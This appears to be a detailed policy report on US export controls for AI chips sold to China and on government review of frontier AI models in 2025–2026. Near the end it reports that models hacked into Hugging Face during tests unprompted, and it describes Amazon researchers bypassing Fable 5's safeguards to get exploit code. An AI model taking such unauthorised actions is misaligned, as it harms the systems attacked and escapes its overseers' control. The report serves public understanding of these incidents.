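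Some supporters of the listing found it weaker than expected. BIS had left out a footnote that extends the restriction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, which it often adds to entries aimed at AI chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 chip controls, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. BIS replied that the listing covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

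BIS's argument seems stronger for the most powerful chips, because the foreign direct product rule already brings them under US law worldwide. The footnote could still matter for less advanced foreign-made chips and other equipment, which may fall outside US rules without it. The listing also doesn't require Megaspeed to give up chips it already has.

One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and says it will pursue every legal option. If Apex asks the ERC to remove it from the list, any one member can block the removal, and Apex would then need a department to appeal on its behalf.

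## When the president and trade negotiators decide: the H20 and H200 chips

BIS approved Nvidia's application to sell 75,000 advanced AI chips to Alibaba at least six months before it put one of Alibaba's subsidiaries on the Entity List. The approval followed a decision that President Trump announced on social media in December 2025. In the eight months before the announcement, his administration had restricted Nvidia's sales to China, allowed them again and demanded a share of the revenue.

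The license committees have little left to decide once the president has promised something to a company or a foreign leader, because he has the final say on every appeal.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after Commerce banned the A800 in 2023. Its TPP is about 2,400, half the limit of 4,800 then in force and less than a sixth of the H200's. But data moves between the chip and its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, not far below the H200's 4,800. The H20 is therefore slow at training a large model but good at running one, since a running model has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly.

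This mattered more after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled American ones by working through problems at length before answering. Such models need a lot of computing power each time someone uses them. The leaders of the House committee on China asked the national security adviser to consider restricting the H20.

The government told Nvidia by letter on April 9, 2025 that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company's securities filing. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Also on April 9, NPR reported that the White House was dropping its plan to restrict the chip after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. If both accounts are right, some officials didn't know what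 others had decided. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

Huang kept lobbying and met Trump in July. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, argued that keeping Nvidia out would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company that it would grant the licenses.

The April requirement was still in force, and the administration had only promised how it would decide applications that the departments hadn't yet reviewed. Twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Commerce to keep the restriction.

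Two cabinet members connected the reversal to trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American negotiators had used the chip as a bargaining point in Geneva and London. Lutnick also said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This argument is hard to reconcile with the trade explanation, because if the sales help the United States, it would have wanted to make them anyway, and allowing them was not a concession for the magnets.

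BIS didn't start issuing the licenses until August 8, two days after Huang met Trump again, the Financial Times reported. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales, and said he had asked for 20 before Huang talked him down. Commerce doesn't seem to have proposed the arrangement. ECRA forbids fees for license applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so it was unclear how the government could lawfully collect the money. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected at least 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. The company sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

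### The H200

In October 2025 Trump considered discussing a more powerful chip, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell, with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick advised against it before the two leaders met in Busan, and that Trump did not raise it. If the report is right, this was the only time that year that officials stopped a sale, and they did it by persuading the president, without needing a license committee to vote.

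The H200, released in 2023, is a generation behind Blackwell, but its TPP is more than six times the H20's. Trump announced on December 8 that he had told Xi he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, attributes the decision to intense lobbying by Huang and says that Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25 percent of these sales.

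This time the administration found a legal mechanism for collecting the payment. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of imported chips, including the H200, and exempted chips meant for American data centers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia owes the tariff when it brings the chips to the United States for testing before they go to China.

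The tariff helps explain why BIS offered case-by-case review in January only for exports from the United States. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would avoid the tariff because it would never pass through American customs. The laboratory test provides a security reason for routing chips through the United States, though an American laboratory could presumably test them in Taiwan. An import tariff also formally avoids the bans on license fees and export taxes, but a critic could argue that a tax that falls mainly on chips about to leave the country is an export tax in practice.

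| Date | Decision | Who started it | Who put it into effect | Who opposed or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a license | Administration officials, after pressure from Congress | Commerce, by letter | Trump, in July |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 | Huang, by lobbying Trump | BIS, which issued licenses in August | Former officials objected; Beijing discouraged purchases |
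| August 2025 | 15 percent revenue share | Trump | Nobody, as of late August | No known objection inside the administration |
| October 2025 | Reduced Blackwell chip for China | Trump considered it | Nobody | Rubio, Greer and Lutnick |
| December 2025 | The H200 allowed, with a 25 percent cut | Trump, after lobbying by Huang | BIS, by a rule; Trump, by a tariff | Beijing held back import approvals |

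### What BIS approved

ECRA lets the congressional committees that oversee export controls release confidential license applications in some circumstances. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used that power on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed in the law's history. Of the 3.4 million chips requested, 879,868 were approved, or about 26 percent.

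Besides any refusals, the other 74 percent may include applications that BIS returned without a decision and applications still pending on May 11, 2026, the date of the tables. The approvals began in December 2025, so BIS may have granted some before January 2026, when it changed its written policy of presuming denial.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers. The table below counts each company together with its subsidiaries.

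| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Social media | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 | | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Search | 43,000 | | 43,000 |
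| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | | 4,000 |
| *All seven* | | *272,000* | *300,000* | *572,000* |

These seven groups account for about 65 percent of the approved chips. The number 75,000 appears so often that BIS was probably using it as a ceiling. If so, the ceiling seems to have applied to each license or supplier, because ByteDance and Tencent each got 75,000 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 more from AMD through subsidiaries.

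A cluster of 75,000 H200s running at 40 percent of its top speed could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in Biden's Diffusion framework, in about 39 days. Its TPP would be nearly 1.2 billion, about 1.5 times what that framework would have allowed most countries through 2027 and about 100 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on data centers.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The list mainly limits business with the Pentagon and doesn't by itself restrict exports. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, the January rule required exporters to confirm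 that their chips weren't for military use, and the Pentagon's listing of these companies is a reason to doubt such assurances.

Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times finding that Commerce cleared New Matrix, a smaller Beijing firm with an empty office, to assemble servers with H200s. The firm has ties to Wise Road, a Chinese investment company on the Entity List. Mast's committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. A visit before the sale would have found New Matrix's empty office, though that wouldn't prove smuggling. BIS makes very few such visits anywhere.

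Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia's chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 licenses. According to Stanciuc, two of them said that he sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other departments.

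Kessler has no formal power to do that alone, because a proper objection sends the case to the Operating Committee. Perhaps the committee's chair sided with him and nobody appealed in time. An official at Defense might not have appealed because the president had already announced the sales. BIS could also have treated the objections as late or as lacking a legal basis, or ignored the procedure. The published accounts don't show which of these happened. They also describe pressure in the months before November 2026, so the pressure may have concerned licenses that came after the May tables.

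### Why so few chips arrived

The tables list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped." Little had changed two months after the tables' date. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

American conditions on the sales probably caused some of the delay, but the Chinese government caused much of it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country.

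Beijing had reasons to refuse a chip that its own companies wanted. Each H200 that Alibaba bought would take an order away from Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. Chinese officials had also seen Washington ban the H20 and then allow it again within about three months, so they could hardly count on a steady supply. By refusing the H200, they could also show American negotiators that permission to buy chips wasn't worth much in a trade deal.

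In August 2026 Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import the first H200s, approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed chips outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with American policy, which presumes that licenses for Chinese companies' data centers in places such as Malaysia will be denied. Hong Kong may be the only convenient place that satisfies both governments, because it is outside the mainland but American export rules treat it as part of China. Stanciuc reports that H200s were piling up there in November while Beijing held back approvals.

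Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in its third quarter, which ended in October. Nvidia sold Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $40,000, roughly the H200's price range, Nvidia sold 60,000 to 96,000 of them, around a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. Some of them may be among those waiting in Hong Kong.

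On November 17, Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's exit, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left those sales out of its forecast. Nvidia can afford to lose the Chinese sales, which were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter.

### The truce and the subsidiaries rule

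Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent in April 2025. China responded partly by requiring licenses to export several rare-earth metals and magnets, and some American carmakers soon ran short. Negotiators agreed in Geneva in May to cut tariffs, but Washington complained that the magnets still weren't arriving and restricted sales of chip-design software, among other things. After more talks in London in June, China promised to speed up mineral licenses and the United States lifted the software restriction. Within two weeks, the United States also promised to license the H20.

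The talks also affected which measures BIS held back. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing current and former officials, that the bureau had been under instructions for months to avoid tough moves against China. BIS made no such instruction public, but the later pause in Entity List additions is consistent with one.

BIS did make one tough move, on September 29, 2025. Until then, a company on the Entity List could usually keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that wasn't listed itself. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Their shares were added together, so the rule covered a chip distributor if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent. The rule applied to thousands of companies that BIS had never named, so suppliers had to find out who owned their customers.

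Ten days later China announced far wider controls on rare earths, some of which applied to goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan on October 30. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from November 10, 2025, and China suspended its October mineral controls for a year. China also suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States that it had announced in December 2024, one day after BIS issued new chip controls.

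BIS started the subsidiaries rule and later signed its suspension, but it was the president and his negotiators who decided to suspend it. The decision did not require a vote in a license committee. Companies that had reorganized their customer checks in October could set that work aside in November.

### When the year ended

In November 2026, both governments extended the truce by continuing their suspensions for only about two more months. Their negotiators had met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23 for an eighth round of talks, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

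| Measure | Imposed by | Suspended through |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List limits on subsidiaries | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities | China | About January 10, 2027 |
| Measures against 11 companies on its "unreliable entity" list | China | About January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China | January 27, 2027 |

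The Federal Register received the American extension at 4:15 p.m. on November 5. According to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick gave his Oval Office warning about a trade war that same afternoon. The docket number dates from October 27, so BIS was working on the extension before that meeting.

Kessler signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS classed it as "not significant," which exempts a rule from the usual White House budget office review, and left the public comments on the original rule for later. It published the extension on November 9, the day the first suspension was due to end, so suppliers had only a few days' notice that they wouldn't have to resume checking who owns their customers.

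DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce, but BIS gave no reason for it and mentioned neither China nor the talks. China's Commerce Ministry was more open, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes it as saying that China's extension carried out what was agreed in the eighth round of talks. Under the Chinese suspension, exporters still have to apply for permission to trade with those 16 entities, much as American companies do for the H200.

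The next few weeks tested Lutnick's warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its restrictions on remote access on November 19 and said they would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It listed Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary on November 23. The next day, China announced that it would keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports suspended for another two months, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

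Two American restrictions aimed at Chinese AI companies didn't immediately end the truce. This evidence is limited, because Beijing may have settled the mineral extension in September and may still retaliate when the suspensions expire in January. But it weakens the argument that Commerce had to delay more than 100 listings to protect mineral supplies.

### The case for selling and bargaining

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs with Nvidia's software, CUDA, and would find it hard to switch. Without those chips, they would have to get Huawei's chips to work, and their orders would pay for Huawei to improve them. Some evidence supports this argument. Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products in China in its 2025 fiscal year, so the country's technology companies clearly valued them. Beijing also moved money to local suppliers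 after the 2025 restriction on chip-design software, which fits the argument.

The H200 is a poor test of this argument because so few of the chips arrived. But Beijing's behavior suggests that it wanted to avoid dependence. If Chinese officials limit imports to what domestic chipmakers can't yet supply, American sales will fill temporary gaps without winning lasting customers. James reports that domestic chips had already taken over much of the market by August 2026.

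Another problem with the argument is that dependence gives Washington leverage over China only if Washington might cut off supplies, and each cutoff gives Chinese companies more reason to switch suppliers. The H20 ban of April 2025 probably did more to persuade them to switch than speeches in Beijing could have. Sales with no threat of a cutoff would build more dependence but give up the leverage.

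Huang was the best-known advocate of selling to China. He knew the market better than most officials, but his company stood to earn billions of dollars from the policy he recommended. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, a claim that has looked less credible since the Megaspeed affair. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* compares what he told Congress in December 2026 with earlier statements like this one.

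The separate case for using controls as leverage doesn't require anyone to become dependent. China can stop American factories by withholding magnets, and tariffs alone didn't change that in 2025. Export controls gave American negotiators something else to offer, because they could agree to ease them. Supporters can point to the software restriction, which Washington imposed in May and lifted after China agreed to speed up mineral exports. They can also point to China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China had imposed that ban nearly a year before the subsidiaries rule, so suspending it did more than restore the situation of September 2025.

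Much of the rest of the deal only reversed recent measures. BIS had issued the subsidiaries rule, China had responded with wider mineral controls, and each government then gave up what it had just imposed. The United States ended the year with mineral supplies it might have had anyway, and without a rule meant to close a gap in the Entity List. A negotiator might answer that China had prepared its October controls well in advance and would have found another occasion to use them. That is plausible, since a system of that size takes more than ten days to write, but outsiders can't verify it.

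### The case against trading controls

The opposite view was official policy under Biden. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Chinese officials in Beijing in 2023 that the United States would not negotiate over national security. The reasoning is that a control exists because a product is dangerous in the wrong hands. If an H200 can help the Chinese military design weapons or break into computer networks, it can still do so after China agrees to sell magnets.

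Opponents also worry about the lesson Beijing will draw from each deal. China regained access to the H20 after restricting magnets in April 2025, and it got relief from the subsidiaries rule after restricting minerals more widely in October. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the next American control will also be negotiable. American allies may conclude something similar and hesitate to give up their own companies' sales for a restriction that Washington might later trade away.

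The sequence fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Trump was also under pressure from Nvidia, and his advisers disagreed about the H20 on its merits, so the magnets may have mattered less than Lutnick and Bessent suggested. The freeze on listings more clearly weakened export controls, because companies that officials had reportedly approved for the Entity List could keep buying American goods without the new restrictions while the talks went on.

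A rule against ever bargaining over export controls is hard to defend. ECRA allows controls for foreign policy reasons as well as military ones, and governments normally bargain over foreign policy. BIS gave up some of its authority over Dutch chipmaking machines once the Netherlands introduced its own controls. Few critics object to that bargain, because the United States got a security benefit in return. Access to rare-earth magnets is arguably a security benefit too, since missiles and fighter jets contain them.

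The revenue share is much harder to justify on those grounds. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full price of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, the government collected about $600 million. That money does not reduce the chips' military risk, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more of them. The sum is small for the US Treasury, but if Nvidia had sold all 272,000 chips approved for the buyers in the table at $30,000 each, the government's share would have been about $2 billion.

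Whether the government can reverse its concessions also matters. BIS can let the subsidiaries rule return on January 10, but by then listed companies will have had 14 months to stock up through their subsidiaries, and BIS can't recall the H200s that Chinese companies bought in the third quarter.

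## How the US government decides who may use a frontier model

BIS can't recall an H200 once a Chinese company has it, but an American developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers because of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new model because two White House offices had asked it to. Apparently no license committee voted on either decision.

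### Copied weights and online access

Export officials can do little about a copied model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. BIS put closed weights on its control list in January 2025, but never enforced the entry and has since removed it.

Most users never receive a model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, which return answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had long treated such remote use as outside its rules if the user received no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks it.

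Online access gives the government an advantage because users of a closed model depend on its developer every time they use it, and only a few American companies run the most capable ones. An official who can persuade or compel one of those companies can change who uses its model anywhere in the world. Officials have almost no control over who uses a model once its weights are public.

### The companies choose their partners

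The companies began restricting access themselves. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations so that they could repair their own systems first. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that some government agencies wanted to join and that the White House discussed terms with the company.

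OpenAI did something similar on May 7, when it gave selected security teams GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model with fewer restrictions on security work. Machine Herald (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" days earlier.

By then the government was already trying to influence the list of partners. On April 30 it told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organizations, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Officials reportedly worried about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government along with everyone else. A large customer might share the concern about computing power, which is unrelated to who might misuse the model.

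In early May, Commerce also announced agreements to test models from three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

### The June 2 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after officials argued for weeks about how strict it should be. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with an abandoned draft from May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30.

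*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. The director determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model," using classified tests of how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security design the tests and the rest of the review, and must consult Commerce, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

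This part of the order assigns the national security adviser no role, though the three departments may bring in other agencies. National Security Council (NSC) staff, who would normally coordinate a question that divides several departments, could therefore be left out.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its first trusted partners, whom it chooses together with the government. News reports often describe the period instead as a wait before public release. If a company hands over a model on September 1 and the government uses all 30 days, the partners get it on October 1. The public has to wait until the partner stage is over, and the order doesn't limit how long that stage can last.

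The order also provides no way to stop a company from releasing a model, even if the NSA concludes that the model is too dangerous. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section on model reviews authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by means other than the order. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners.

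Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Their report reached the government. Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

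It was an "is informed" letter, the type BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's chips, but Lutnick signed this one himself. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Americans could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on short notice, so it shut off access for everyone.

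Mayer Brown explains that Commerce relied partly on its power under ECRA to set interim controls on emerging technologies, which BIS doesn't seem to have used for AI chips. It also relied on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services, which is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own offices. The law firm considers it new for Commerce to treat a model itself as controlled technology and online access as an export. In its November rule on data centers, BIS went back to the older view of remote use.

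The evidence of danger looks thin in Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the same attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If this account is right, the government shut off a model over capabilities that people could easily get elsewhere.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have known things they didn't share. They could also reasonably have worried that a method that worked on a minor task would work on a serious one, and shutting off the model would have given them time to find out. That worry is a better argument for a pause of a few days than for a worldwide license requirement with no end date.

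The controls lasted 18 days. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser that spring, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable 5 to return as soon as possible. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, though DW notes that the administration didn't reveal how it would vet them. On June 30 he withdrew the letter entirely, citing BIS's assessment of the remaining risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

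By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarizes, connected the decision to the company's promises to look for security risks and fix them, among other things. Anthropic also publicly offered the government early access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company made the offer as it was being released from a legal order.

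### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI received no such letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Altman discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

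Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reports that Altman told employees the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis." Cybersecurity Dive quotes OpenAI's public objection that this shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from network defenders, among others.

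The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office that began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, tested the model. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Caputo and Curi that the administration had approved a wide release, and OpenAI launched the model two days later.

A White House official disputed that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

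The official was right that OpenAI needed no license, but the order doesn't bar licensing altogether. The clause limits only what officials may do under the order's section on model reviews, and another clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. Commerce had used those powers against Anthropic less than a month before. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

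### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

The June order had called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and on July 14 the White House launched it as Gold Eagle. Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies that volunteer to take part, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). AI can now find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, and several companies may be scanning the same program at once. Gold Eagle is meant to reduce this duplication, confirm which flaws are real and get the most dangerous ones fixed first.

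Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which companies could use new models. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partners in their restricted-access programs. Quartz (2026) gives the same account but adds that the White House denied it and repeated that companies make these decisions. Quartz also describes Fable 5 as still restricted on July 20, nearly three weeks after Anthropic had restored it, so its summary may not be fully reliable.

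The White House announcement (2026) describes only the work on software flaws. The June order covers trusted partners in a separate section, under which the developer and the government choose them together. CNBC's sources may have confused the two programs, or officials may have given Gold Eagle a job that the order didn't assign to it.

The government was already choosing users before CNBC's report. Lutnick's June 26 letter determined who could use Mythos 5, about 100 organizations by Quartz's count, and officials had approved OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6. The main new claim in CNBC's report was that this arrangement was permanent.

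### The unpublished framework

The departments had until August 1 to design the review. On August 3 a White House official said they had finished on time. The next day, representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through the text at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration planned to show the text only to participating companies. CBS News (2026) found that it was still unpublished on September 10, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

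Outsiders therefore know about the review only from the order and from people who attended the meetings. No single office seems to run it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick were jointly leading the work, and that the White House had put no single official or department in charge. Cairncross left in November. Even in September, sources told Caputo and Curi that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

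CAISI did the known testing of GPT-5.6 and of Fable 5's safeguards, but the order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Commerce is only one of the offices the departments must consult. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the administration over who should review models. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI's tests had given outsiders some view of what the government was finding.

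The framework covers a model if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to people who described the text to Caputo and Curi. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art." One source summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean." In principle, developers can ask the government whether their models are covered.

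The exclusion of open models is odd on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 after a problem came to light, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies, so a review before release would be the government's last chance to act. The exclusion makes more sense commercially, because American open models compete with Chinese ones that face no American review. Nvidia had staff at the August meetings, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, was a prominent advocate of open models.

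The framework apparently has no standard for telling the public about serious incidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents. 高 reports that the models did this during tests without being told to. A review that measures how well a model can hack might not show whether it will try to unprompted.

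### What a company risks by refusing

The table compares the three restrictions of June and July.

| Model | Legal form | Who had access | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Letter from Commerce | Nobody | 19 days, until July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | Letter from Commerce | Nobody at first, then about 100 organizations | 14 days until the first partners returned |
| GPT-5.6 | Request from the White House | About 20 companies | 13 days, until July 9 |

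OpenAI's customers had to wait 13 days because of a request that the company was free to reject. But it had practical reasons to accept. Anthropic's models were offline when the request arrived, and Commerce had shown that it could send a letter that took effect at once, without a public rule, a committee vote or a warning. A court might eventually find such a letter unlawful, but a company could lose far more than 13 days of sales while it waited for a ruling.

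The government has other ways to hurt a developer, as the Pentagon showed when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement as a system of "soft compliance." In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

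Fear only partly explains the companies' cooperation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the letter to Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. Early testing can find problems that would embarrass a company later, and developers can tell nervous customers that they have worked with CAISI.

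No company is publicly known to have refused a review. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the August meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement. Companies that weren't invited had no proposal to accept or refuse. Anthropic came closest to refusing openly in June, when it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a fair process set by law, but it complied with the letter. A refusal might stay private, since the negotiations are confidential and both sides would have reasons not to disclose it.

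A company also loses protection when the government makes no official decision. BIS has to give reasons when it intends to deny a chip license, and the exporter can respond and then appeal. But a developer has no denial to appeal if officials ask it to wait another week. The June order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court and no appeal from the NSA director's decision that a model is covered.

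In September the administration added another voluntary arrangement, an accord between Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord isn't binding, but a missed deadline would be visible.

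### Secrecy and the large companies

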